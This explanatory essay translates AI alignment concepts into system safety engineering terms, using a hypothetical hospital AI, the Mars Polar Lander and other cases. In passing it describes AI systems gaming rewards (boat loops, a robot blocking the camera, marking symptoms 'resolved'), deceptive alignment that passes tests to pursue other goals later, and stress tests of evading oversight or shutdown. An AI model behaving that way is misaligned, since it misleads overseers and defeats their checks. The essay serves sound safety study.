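# Alignment terms translated into the vocabulary of system safety engineering

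## The basic terms of alignment and of safety engineering

AI alignment means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. The term also refers to the research field that works toward this goal. System safety engineering is an older discipline that grew out of the American missile and space programs and studies how to keep complex machinery from causing deaths and other serious harm. Both fields study technology that does what its makers did not want, but they developed separately, and knowing one field's terms is not much help in understanding the other's.

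### The terms of alignment

In *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe its aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They say the field focuses more on a system's objectives than on its abilities. For example, a taxi driver who deliberately takes a longer route to raise the fare has an alignment problem, while one who gets lost lacks ability.

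The other terms depend on how developers build these systems. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes out the behavior line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the measure is a reward, a number that rates what the system has just done. Developers usually don't know how to compute a number that captures everything they want, and this causes much of the trouble.

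*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. If a call center pays its staff per closed call, some will soon start hanging up on difficult customers. Ji and colleagues trace the problem to proxy rewards, which are easy to measure but leave out part of what people care about. They count reward hacking as one kind of specification gaming, since a system can also exploit a bug in a simulator, but the two terms are often used interchangeably.

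*Goal misgeneralization* means learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new situations. The standard research example is an AI player trained on the video game CoinRun, in levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the player still ran and jumped as well as before, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the training levels.

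*Deceptive alignment* means behaving as intended during training or testing in order to pursue a different goal later, like an employee who follows every rule during probation to get the keys to the safe and steal from it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, links the problem to situational awareness, an AI system's ability to understand its own circumstances. If a system has a goal in the real world and can tell that it is being tested, it has a reason to pass the test first.

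*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI work that humans cannot easily check. A homeowner who cannot judge new wiring can pay a second electrician to look for mistakes. Alignment researchers hope to check AI work in a similar way, often by using another AI system as the reviewer.

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown, much like a learner driver's readiness to let the instructor use the second brake pedal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the usual test, in which researchers give a model a goal and some tools, add a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight, and watch whether it stays within its limits. CSIS emphasizes that these are stress tests, and a bad result does not mean that the model behaves that way in ordinary use.

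*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Similarly, a person who lights a garden bonfire may want to put it out but be unable to because it has spread beyond the reach of the hose. Engineers use the phrase more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats the safety of any system, with or without AI, as a matter of avoiding loss of control.

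### A hospital system as the example

A hypothetical hospital AI system can illustrate the vocabularies of both alignment and safety engineering. The system diagnoses patients, proposes treatment and escalates cases to a human doctor when necessary. The example comes from *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) by Foretellix, a company that makes tools for verifying automated vehicles.

An AI lab trains a general model, a medical company turns it into a diagnostic product, and a hospital adapts the product to its own wards. Each team works from a specification with rules that later teams must follow and recommendations that they may override. Every specification also has gaps. Some are deliberate, but many exist because nobody thought of the situation.

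Foretellix describes a real case of such a gap outside medicine. A delivery robot stood still at the end of a street crossing and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road. No one had written down that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe, though it was obvious afterwards. In the hospital case, the lab, the company or the hospital could have made the equivalent omission, and the patient would have no way of telling which one did.

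Foretellix calls a system aligned if it reliably does what its principals, the people it acts for, intend, within the constraints they impose and across the situations where they use it. A system that diagnoses well on the day shift but badly at night does not meet the last condition.

### Where the engineering discipline came from

Aircraft designers long relied on trial and error. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, describes this method, known in the trade as fly-fix-fly. Designers built an aircraft, flew it until a problem appeared, corrected the problem, and flew it again. The method worked best with low, slow aircraft and didn't suit nuclear weapons and spacecraft, which had to be safe the first time.

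Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, wrote much of the discipline's current theory. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, recounts that after the Second World War the nuclear, airline and chemical industries and the US military each developed their own approach to safety. Nuclear and airline engineers changed their designs slowly and relied on experience. Missile builders had little experience to rely on, and their approach became known as "system safety". It developed alongside nuclear and airline safety more than it gave rise to them, although people often speak of the three as one tradition.

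On the Atlas missile of the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management.

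Minuteman, a later missile, was the first weapon whose contracts required a formal safety program. Its engineers drew fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and work back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* names Minuteman as the technique's first successful use. NASA built a similar program after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In 1969 the Department of Defense gathered its safety requirements into a standard, MIL-STD-882, which is still in use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends a recent edition as a base for AI risk frameworks.

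### The terms of safety engineering

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. In their handbook for practicing engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) have the stakeholders themselves list the losses, which can include death, injury, leaked data or a failed mission. In the hospital, one loss would be a patient's death from a treatable illness.

A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because losses also depend on conditions they can't control. For example, whether a radioactive release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. A nuclear plant's engineers can't control the wind, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. "Brake failure" is a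 possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Analysts who start from a list of broken parts tend to overlook causes that involve no broken part.

For the hospital system, a hazard might be that a severely ill patient is in the system's care and no doctor knows how ill the patient is. This is a hazard even if the patient survives, perhaps because a nurse happens to notice. The wording does not specify the cause, which could be a wrong diagnosis, a dead pager or a typing mistake at admission.

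A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard. Leveson and Thomas write one by negating the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". In the hospital, the constraint is that a doctor must know the condition of every severely ill patient in the system's care. A further constraint can cover failures of the first. If a severe case goes unreported, ward staff must find out in time to treat it. Neither constraint prescribes a solution, because engineers who write "install a second alarm" at this stage may never look for something better.

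*Risk* usually means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model that produces biased text. The hazard is that the text harms some groups of people disproportionately, and the risk assessment rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) instead defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, because Leveson distrusts the probabilities. Leveson had argued earlier that engineers who know enough about a design error to estimate its probability would do better to remove the error. This argument is convincing for design errors but less so for worn bearings, whose failure rates come from long records.

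In security, a *threat* is an event, often caused by an adversary, that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. Tampering with the laboratory results that reach the hospital system is a security threat, but it can also be a safety problem because it may create a hazard for the patient.

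Definitions of *error*, *fault* and *failure* vary among engineers and standards. Khlaaf follows an international standard for software vocabulary, which defines an error as a wrong state or a human mistake, a fault as the result of that error in the software, and a failure as the system's inability to do its job within specified limits. If a programmer at the medical company confuses pounds with kilograms, that mistake is the error. The resulting wrong conversion in the dosing software is the fault, and it may remain there for months. The failure occurs when the system first doses a patient whose weight arrives in pounds, and the dose falls outside its limits.

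A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It applies only to that use, so a safety case for using the hospital system on adults with minor complaints does not justify using it in intensive care.

### The accident as a chain of events

In the traditional account, an accident begins when something breaks, and each event follows directly from the ones before it. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a steel tank. Moisture corrodes the metal and weakens it until, at a certain operating pressure, the tank ruptures and its fragments injure someone nearby. On this view, an engineer prevents the accident by breaking the chain of events somewhere, for example with a coating against moisture, thicker steel, or a wall between the tank and the workers.

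Engineers can also use the chain to estimate how often harm could occur. Suppose a dangerous surge in pressure hurts someone only if a relief valve sticks and an alarm fails to sound. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 surges, the alarm fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, then both happen once in 1,000 × 100, or 100,000, surges. Safety engineers have built methods on calculations of this kind.

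Leveson and Thomas list the conditions such methods require. The parts must operate independently and behave the same in isolation as they do inside the whole system. There must be no feedback loops between them, and analysts must be able to examine their interactions two at a time. Failures must also be random, so that there is a failure rate to measure. These conditions were close enough to true for the electromechanical equipment of the 1950s.

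Software does not wear out the way a bearing does. Khlaaf calls software failures systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same circumstances do, until someone changes the design. How often a program has failed so far gives little idea of what it will do in new circumstances.

### An accident in which no part broke

Leveson and Thomas use NASA's Mars Polar Lander to show how a system can fail even when its parts work. The spacecraft left Earth on January 3, 1999, and CBS News reported that all contact with it ended on December 3 as it approached Mars.

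The lander slowed its fall with descent engines controlled by software, which had to shut them down immediately at touchdown to avoid damaging the craft. A sensor in each of the three legs was meant to detect the ground. The sensors were very sensitive, and the jolt of the legs unfolding high above the surface produced a false signal. Engineers expect such noise from moving machinery, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the people who wrote them assumed that the software would not yet be reading the sensors. The software engineers had decided to start reading them early to spread the load on the processor. As a result, the program registered a landing while the craft was still falling and shut the engines down about 40 meters up. According to the investigation that CBS News covered, the lander would then have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

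The system test on Earth might have exposed the problem, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly, so the false signal did not show up. Nobody repeated the test with the right wiring.

This account is a reconstruction, because the craft sent back no data during its descent. The review board found "compelling evidence" for the early shutdown but could not rule out other causes, such as an unsurvivable landing site or a collision with the parachute, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Leveson and Thomas tell the story with more certainty. The engineering lesson still holds, because the design flaw was real whether or not it destroyed the craft.

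Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part meets its specification over time. By that measure the lander's parts were fine, since the sensors behaved as such sensors normally do and the software carried out its requirements exactly. A more reliable program would have shut the engines down at the same height, and a fourth leg with a fourth sensor of the same type would presumably have sent the same false signal. There was no unreliable part for the usual remedies to fix. Safety is an *emergent property* of the whole system and its interactions, so Leveson considers it meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing what the valve connects to.

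One could fairly say that the requirements failed, and the omission counts as an error under the software definitions above. But a method that examines how each part might depart from its specification will not find a mistake in the specification itself.

### The control loop

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints. A broken part is one way this can happen, so the model still covers the tank rupture. It also covers the lander, because nothing in the design enforced the constraint that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and engineers need separate methods to apply it. The main method for analyzing hazards in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

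The basic unit of STAMP is the control loop. In a household heating system, the thermostat is the *controller*, and the air in the room is the *controlled process*, whose state has to stay within limits. Turning the heating on or off is the *control action*, and the thermometer reading is the *feedback*. The feedback updates the *process model*, the controller's representation of the process's state, which the controller uses to determine its next action. Here the process model is little more than a single number for the temperature.

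Faults can occur anywhere in the loop. The heater may not respond to the command, or the thermometer may be slow. The most instructive accidents involve the process model, because a controller whose model is wrong can follow its rules correctly and still cause harm. On the lander, the software was the controller, the descent was the controlled process, engine shutdown was the control action, and the leg sensors supplied the feedback. The process model had the value "landed" while the lander was still 40 meters above the ground.

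People are controllers too, and their process models go wrong in much the same way. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone, including the designers, believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the pellets' composition had since changed and no one had repeated the tests. The operators thought the pressure swings were normal during startup and kept adding heat. Meanwhile, an automatic device closed off the exhaust system to keep liquid out of it, as its designers intended, which trapped the gas.

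In the hospital, the AI system is a controller and the patient's care is the controlled process. Its control actions are proposing a treatment and calling a doctor. It receives test results and nurses' notes as feedback, and its process model is its current picture of the patient. An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard when the controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong duration. A clear example is not calling a doctor when a patient is severely ill. Calling too late is nearly as bad, and calling about every patient can also be unsafe if the doctor then misses the one who is dying.

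Most systems have several control loops, one above another. The doctor controls the AI system by accepting or overruling its proposals, and relies on its feedback to decide which to do. Hospital managers set the doctor's workload. A regulator decides what the hospital may use the system for, and the medical company and the AI lab shape its behavior less directly, through training and updates. Each of them bases its decisions on a process model of the level below, and the doctor's understanding of the patient may come largely from the AI system that the doctor is supposed to check.

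## Matching terms, and why "safe" does not mean "aligned"

Translating an alignment term takes more than finding an engineering word that sounds similar. A good match tells an engineer what kind of problem this is and what to do about it. The following procedure checks for both:

1. Name the loss that the term concerns, such as a patient's death. Some terms turn out not to concern any particular loss.
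2. Locate the problem in the system. It might lie in the instructions people gave, in the model, in the feedback that reaches it, or in the organization around it.
3. Find the engineering term for a problem of that kind in that place.
4. Ask what method comes with the term. Calling something a hazard, for instance, commits the analyst to writing a safety constraint against it.
5. Ask what meaning the alignment term has that the engineering term lacks.

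There are four possible verdicts. A term is *the same* if the engineering term and its method carry over intact. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If one is supposed to check the other, their shared limitations are an ordinary case of common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

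In a *partial match*, the engineering term fits but some of the meaning is lost. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", thresholds past which a model may pose heightened risk unless developers add protections. McDermid and colleagues find "particular risk" a closer match for these levels than "hazard" or "failure mode". The term covers failures with far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. But a burst engine is always bad, while an AI system that can acquire computing power by itself might use it harmlessly, to search for signs of cancer or to draw cats.

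"Red teaming" is a case of *same word with a different meaning*. As Khlaaf explains, a cybersecurity red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf thinks they probably want boundary or stress testing.

Finally, a term may have *no counterpart*. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) see no analogue in traditional safety engineering for harms from autonomous AI agents. This verdict needs the most care, because an analyst who stops looking too soon will also reach it.

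### Alignment as a system requirement

"Aligned" describes whether an AI system pursues what its users intend. The term can apply to a system that recommends films or one that doses morphine, without reference to any loss. But "safe" means little until someone has said who or what could be harmed.

Khlaaf translates alignment as *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy intent or stakeholders' needs. Khlaaf argues that intent and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety concerns harm to the system's surroundings, which a system can cause by failing to meet a requirement or by meeting one.

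In Khlaaf's example, an automated car has a system requirement to get into the appropriate lane for an upcoming turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

Suppose the car is moving at 15 meters per second and changes lanes in front of a driver doing 20. Braking at the limit, the other driver needs 2.5 seconds to slow by 5 meters per second, and the gap shrinks by about 6 meters in that time. It shrinks by another 5 meters during one second of reaction time. So if the gap starts at less than about 11 meters, the car breaks the safety requirement even if it then makes the turn perfectly.

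Aviation offers some evidence that this distinction matters. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate verification, which checks that a system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that those requirements cover all the hazards. They say that every modern aircraft accident has involved requirements validation and none has come from a failure of verification. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down. Its designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. The claim about accidents is sweeping and presumably concerns aircraft systems rather than every crash, but it fits Khlaaf's argument well.

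Engineers also apply validation and verification to requirements, and AI researchers have begun to use the same headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, puts specification, validation and verification in its chapter on developing trustworthy systems. It lists "system safety assessment" separately, under risk assessment.

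A risk assessment rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and calling a system "aligned" provides neither rating. Khlaaf's example of a biased language model has "critical" severity and "occasional" likelihood, which is 2C on the grid that Khlaaf adapts from the American military standard. A skin-cancer classifier whose training data lacks darker skin is rated 2B, which is equally severe but more likely. Engineers then change the design and rate the hazard again.

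The "occasional" band is so wide that, if it applies to each response, a million responses would include anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 biased ones. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating such likelihoods for AI is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. But even a rough rating helps, because a risk assessment would rank a film recommender that favors long films very differently from a hospital system that favors one company's drugs, while "misaligned" describes both.

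"Aligned" partially matches "meets its requirements." A requirement is a statement that engineers can test, while alignment also covers intentions that nobody wrote down. Alignment researchers also care about what a system is pursuing, which may differ between two systems that pass the same tests.

### When the intent includes avoiding harm

One objection to Khlaaf is that people usually intend their machines not to hurt anyone. Some accounts of alignment include this intention explicitly. According to McDermid and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's Model Spec, which guides the training of its models, lists benefiting humanity and complying with the law as objectives. Foretellix's definition of alignment in the hospital example also includes the constraints that principals impose. On these broader accounts, a car that forces another driver to brake hard is already misaligned.

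Khlaaf anticipates the objection and replies that risk assessment and extra oversight are necessary no matter how good the intent is. A system that meets well-intentioned specifications can still cause harm that nobody investigated, especially if it is complex and its failure modes are unknown.

This seems right, because "benefit humanity" gives a tester nothing to measure. To get from that goal to 2 meters per second squared, someone has to imagine the other car, work out what its driver can cope with, and choose a number. A broader definition of alignment makes safety part of the goal, but someone still has to do the hazard analysis.

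The reply does weaken Khlaaf's claim that alignment should not even count as a subset of safety. If the requirements include avoiding harm, meeting them is one way to prevent harm, like having good brakes.

Even under the broader definition, an aligned system can still be unsafe. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, the hospital system can pursue the patient's recovery and respect every constraint, yet treat the wrong disease. We could define "aligned" to exclude this case too, but then the word would only mean that everything works, including the laboratory.

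A system can also be safe but of little use. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a forum post about AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability), favors the term "alignment" and treats safety as only one part of the problem. It objects, among other things, that people hear "AI safety" and think that building a "useless-but-safe AGI" would count as winning.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask, as philosophers, which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They answer that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They reject limiting the field to catastrophes. They also reject treating it as a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people as a means to other goals, and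 proposals to license models by the computing power used in training.

Like Khlaaf, they put harm at the center. They count alignment research as safety research if it aims to reduce harm. This is compatible with Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety, because they classify research projects by aim, while Khlaaf classifies properties of systems. For example, a team can study brakes to save lives, even though a car with excellent brakes can still be unsafe.

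They argue against the engineering view partly by comparing imagined research communities. In their comparison, a community that ranks projects by expected harm reduction does better than one that also insists on engineering methods. This is plausible if the community can estimate harm reduction well. But Khlaaf complains that AI developers lack adequate risk analyses, and a community without them could easily rank its projects badly.

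### Safety and reliability

The parts of the Mars Polar Lander met their specifications, but the design was still unsafe. The opposite case, an unreliable part in a safe system, is common in engineering. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) explains how AI can be such a part.

Their example is a modern car that uses cameras and AI for adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They count only lane assist and collision avoidance as true safety functions, and they argue that neither needs AI. Lane assist could use sensors that follow a cable in the road, and collision avoidance could use radar or laser ranging with simple rules. If the AI in the cruise control then misbehaves, it will probably trigger the collision avoidance, and the car will brake more often than it should. This makes the car unreliable but not necessarily dangerous,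 so the manufacturer usually needs much less rigorous evidence about the AI.

This works only if a simple, independent function can recognize the danger and respond to it. Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to physical systems and leave out how people interact with AI. In the hospital, a simple rule could trigger a call to a doctor whenever a patient's blood pressure collapses. But no simple rule will catch every wrong diagnosis in a patient who still looks well, so those errors by the AI system remain a safety problem. Needless braking on a busy highway can also cause harm.

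### Can a model be safe, or only its use?

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Like Leveson, Habli treats safety as a property of the whole system. Safety also depends on the system's context, such as a doctor's ability to spot a biased diagnosis or a hospital's reliance on AI to make up for missing staff. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it and what the alternatives are, and an undeployed model has none of this context.

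In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque models intractable and conclude that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI. Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted part and check it from outside. Their earlier paper cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

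Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, goes further in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), arguing that AI is a component and that components cannot be safe or unsafe. A hard disk has a specified error rate and average time between failures, but these do not determine whether it is safe. A disk that holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records is part of an unsafe system, while the same disk in an array copied across three distant data centers may be part of a safe one. Similarly, a model is harmless when it can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog", but not when it recommends diagnoses in a rural emergency room that has no doctor.

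A follow-up, *Chatbots* (2026), applies this to general-purpose assistants. Their goal is to answer whatever the user asks, so nobody can list all the possible losses, and Snover concludes that making these assistants safe is impossible. A banking chatbot is manageable because engineers can block inputs and outputs unrelated to banking. This is a good argument for narrow products, but "impossible" seems too strong, since engineers never list every loss for a car either.

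Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, add that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email may look like any other urgent message about a project, because the malicious part is the linked web page, which is not in the model's input. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, developers would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defenses outside the model, such as email scanners. They say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

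Engineers do not always hold to the strict view that a component cannot be safe. The aviation regulator certifies engines and propellers, which are components. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 includes the "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyze before they know which vehicle will use it. McDermid and colleagues think this analysis resembles the tests that AI developers run on their models. They warn that the method is difficult in practice because the analyst has to consider every possible use. An electric motor, for example, might drive one wheel or a whole axle.

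*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system. This claim is about where to intervene, so it is compatible with Habli's definition. A builder can strengthen a bridge with better steel without thinking that steel is "safe" in general.

The harder cases are systems in which AI does nearly everything. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that checking such a system will probably require more AI, and they ask for checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than what they monitor. But then someone still has to show that a model, the checker, is reliable. A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* leaves a similar gap by claiming that only applications of a model can be unsafe, apart from "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", meaning models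 that have come to pursue goals of their own. Alignment researchers worry about exactly this exception. Unlike a hard disk in an array, a model with its own goals might try to get around the system that contains its failures.

So it is best to call a system safe only for a stated use, and to describe a model by narrower properties that matter in many uses, such as how often it gives false answers. "Safe" has different meanings in the two fields, because AI researchers often apply it to a model without stating a use.

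### Shared words that mislead

Snover has also built a dictionary of 24 terms for which people should specify the sense they mean. One example in *"Risk" vs. "Risk" vs. "Risk"* (2026) is "oversight", which may mean a kill switch, an audit after the fact or a veto for affected communities. Several words that alignment researchers and safety engineers share also need this clarification.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has expanded, with both benefits and drawbacks. The meaning of "accident" has shifted too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that focuses on "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. For Habli, an accident is an event that causes unintended harm, and malicious harm is a security event.

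"Control" has more than one meaning even within engineering. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that it usually means managing a system's behavior despite disturbances, often through feedback. A "risk control" is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a limit on how hard a care robot can press against a patient.

In machine learning, a "robust" model keeps performing well when its inputs change, including when an attacker changes them. Khlaaf uses "robust" for software built with rigorous techniques to meet a Safety Integrity Level, a target that limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. Narayanan and Kapoor use "failure mode" for people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice. An engineer would normally use it for the way a particular part or function fails, such as a valve that sticks shut.

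| Word | Common meaning in AI research | Common meaning in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prevention of a wide range of AI harms, or sometimes only of catastrophes | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated use |
| Accident | Harmful AI behavior that nobody intended, as opposed to misuse | An event in which unintended harm occurs |
| Control | People's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system | Managing a process, often through feedback; also a measure that reduces a risk |
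| Robustness | Steady performance when inputs change or someone attacks the model | In software, rigorous development to meet a safety target |
| Failure mode | Almost any way in which AI or its use goes wrong | The specific way in which a part or function fails |

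## Translating reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

The distinction between *verification* and *validation* applies beyond safety requirements. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification checks a product against the "shall" statements in its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what the customer wants in the place where people will use it. Barry Boehm's shorter version from 1984, which appears in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, is "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

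Suppose the hospital's specification requires the AI system to call a doctor when a patient's oxygen level drops below 90 percent. A tester can verify this in an afternoon by feeding in low readings. Validation takes longer, because someone has to follow real patients and check whether the system calls a doctor for those who need one. They might find a patient with internal bleeding whose oxygen level stayed normal. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, so it would have passed verification and failed validation.

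### Outer and inner alignment

A trained system has an extra step between the specification and the product. Developers turn their intentions into a reward and training examples, and training turns those into a model. *Outer alignment* means the training objective captures what people want. *Inner alignment* means the model has learned to pursue that objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes a badly chosen objective as a failure of outer alignment and relates goal misgeneralization to failures of inner alignment.

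Outer alignment corresponds closely to validation, since both concern whether people have asked for the right thing. Inner alignment corresponds more loosely to verification, because a verification test examines behavior, and a system can behave well during the test after learning the wrong goal. The CoinRun player did this on every level with the coin at the far end. Validation might have revealed the problem if someone had tried the player on the kind of levels it would meet later.

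Alignment researchers disagree about what causes goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses "under-specification" for a common cause of bad objectives and attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data. An engineer would want to distinguish a missing requirement from a training set that is too limited, because different people have to fix them.

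Sometimes both the reward and the training data need fixing. DeepMind describes a hypothetical coding system whose reward depends on how many of its code changes go into use. The reward is wrong because code with subtle flaws can go into use too. The training data also doesn't distinguish the goal of writing good code from the goal of getting code accepted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, rather than automatically blaming the objective.

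### Reward hacking as a specification error

In *Spec bugs* (2025), Yoav Hollander, the founder of Foretellix, defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". One example is a military targeting device that reset its GPS coordinates after a battery change, as its programmers had intended, which led soldiers using it to call a fatal air strike on themselves. Another is the bridge to Malmö, Sweden, whose planners did not foresee how it would change people's travel.

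Hollander puts several known cases of reward hacking in the same class. An AI player in a boat-racing game went round in loops instead of racing. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects faked it by blocking the camera's view. A chatbot stopped speaking Croatian because Croatians tended to express more negativity than Americans. Hollander points out that people who introduce ordinary spec bugs settle on a simpler, worse design because the problematic situation never occurred to them, not because they are gaming anything.

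Foretellix describes six hypothetical failures of the hospital system, ranging from an innocent error to deliberate deception. The simplest is *reward misspecification*. The system marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this improves its reward, and nobody has said or implied that it shouldn't. An engineer would call this a bug in the specification. Verification will not find it because there is no requirement to check against, but validation can, for instance if nurses re-examine some of the patients whose symptoms the system has marked as resolved. The team then adds the missing requirement and retrains the system.

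Testers have to think of what to look for, which is difficult. Hollander recommends mixing many unusual conditions in the same test, because real accidents often combine them. For example, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck that was driving on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. Testers can also generalize from known bugs. After a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user by standing still, they might ask what a stationary car should do in a tsunami.

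Engineers risk calling every bad outcome a specification error after the fact. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that almost any harm can look "unintended" if nobody recorded the intention beforehand. Großmann would judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. A written requirement provides such a target. When harm reveals a gap in the requirements, engineers can record the gap as their own error without concluding that the system disobeyed them.

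### Goal misgeneralization as a gap in coverage

In Foretellix's example of *goal misgeneralization*, a hospital system works impeccably when a doctor is present but cuts corners when none is. The severe cases in its training data were mostly those with a doctor present, so the system learned "be careful when a doctor is present" instead of the intended rule, "be careful when the case is severe". The reward was correct, but both rules fit the data almost equally well.

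Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, divided as follows:

| | Doctor present | No doctor present |
|---|---|---|
| Severe case | 480 cases; both rules call for care | 5 cases; the intended rule calls for care, but the learned rule cuts corners |
| Mild case | 15 cases; the intended rule calls for routine treatment, but the learned rule takes needless care | 500 cases; both rules allow routine treatment |

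The learned rule gives the right result in 980 of the 1,000 cases, or 98 percent, but random testing can easily miss its dangerous failures. If testers draw 200 new cases at random from the same mix, they will get one severe case without a doctor on average, and more than a third of the time they will get none. If they instead test 50 cases of each combination of severity and doctor's presence, they will see the fault immediately. Testers can also check for the learned rule without endangering anyone by using mild cases with a doctor present, where the rule only wastes time.

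An engineer would call this a bug and describe it as a gap in test coverage. Engineers find such gaps with *coverage-driven verification* (CDV), which Hollander helped invent. It became standard for computer chips, and makers of automated vehicles now use it heavily. Testers list the dimensions along which situations vary, such as weather and road type, and cross some of them to make "buckets" like the four cells above. A program then generates many cases for each bucket, varying everything else at random, and automatic checks flag bad behavior. Randomness is the easiest way to add variety, according to Foretellix (2016). The testers record how thoroughly they have tested each bucket and how often the system fails there, and refine the buckets as they learn more.

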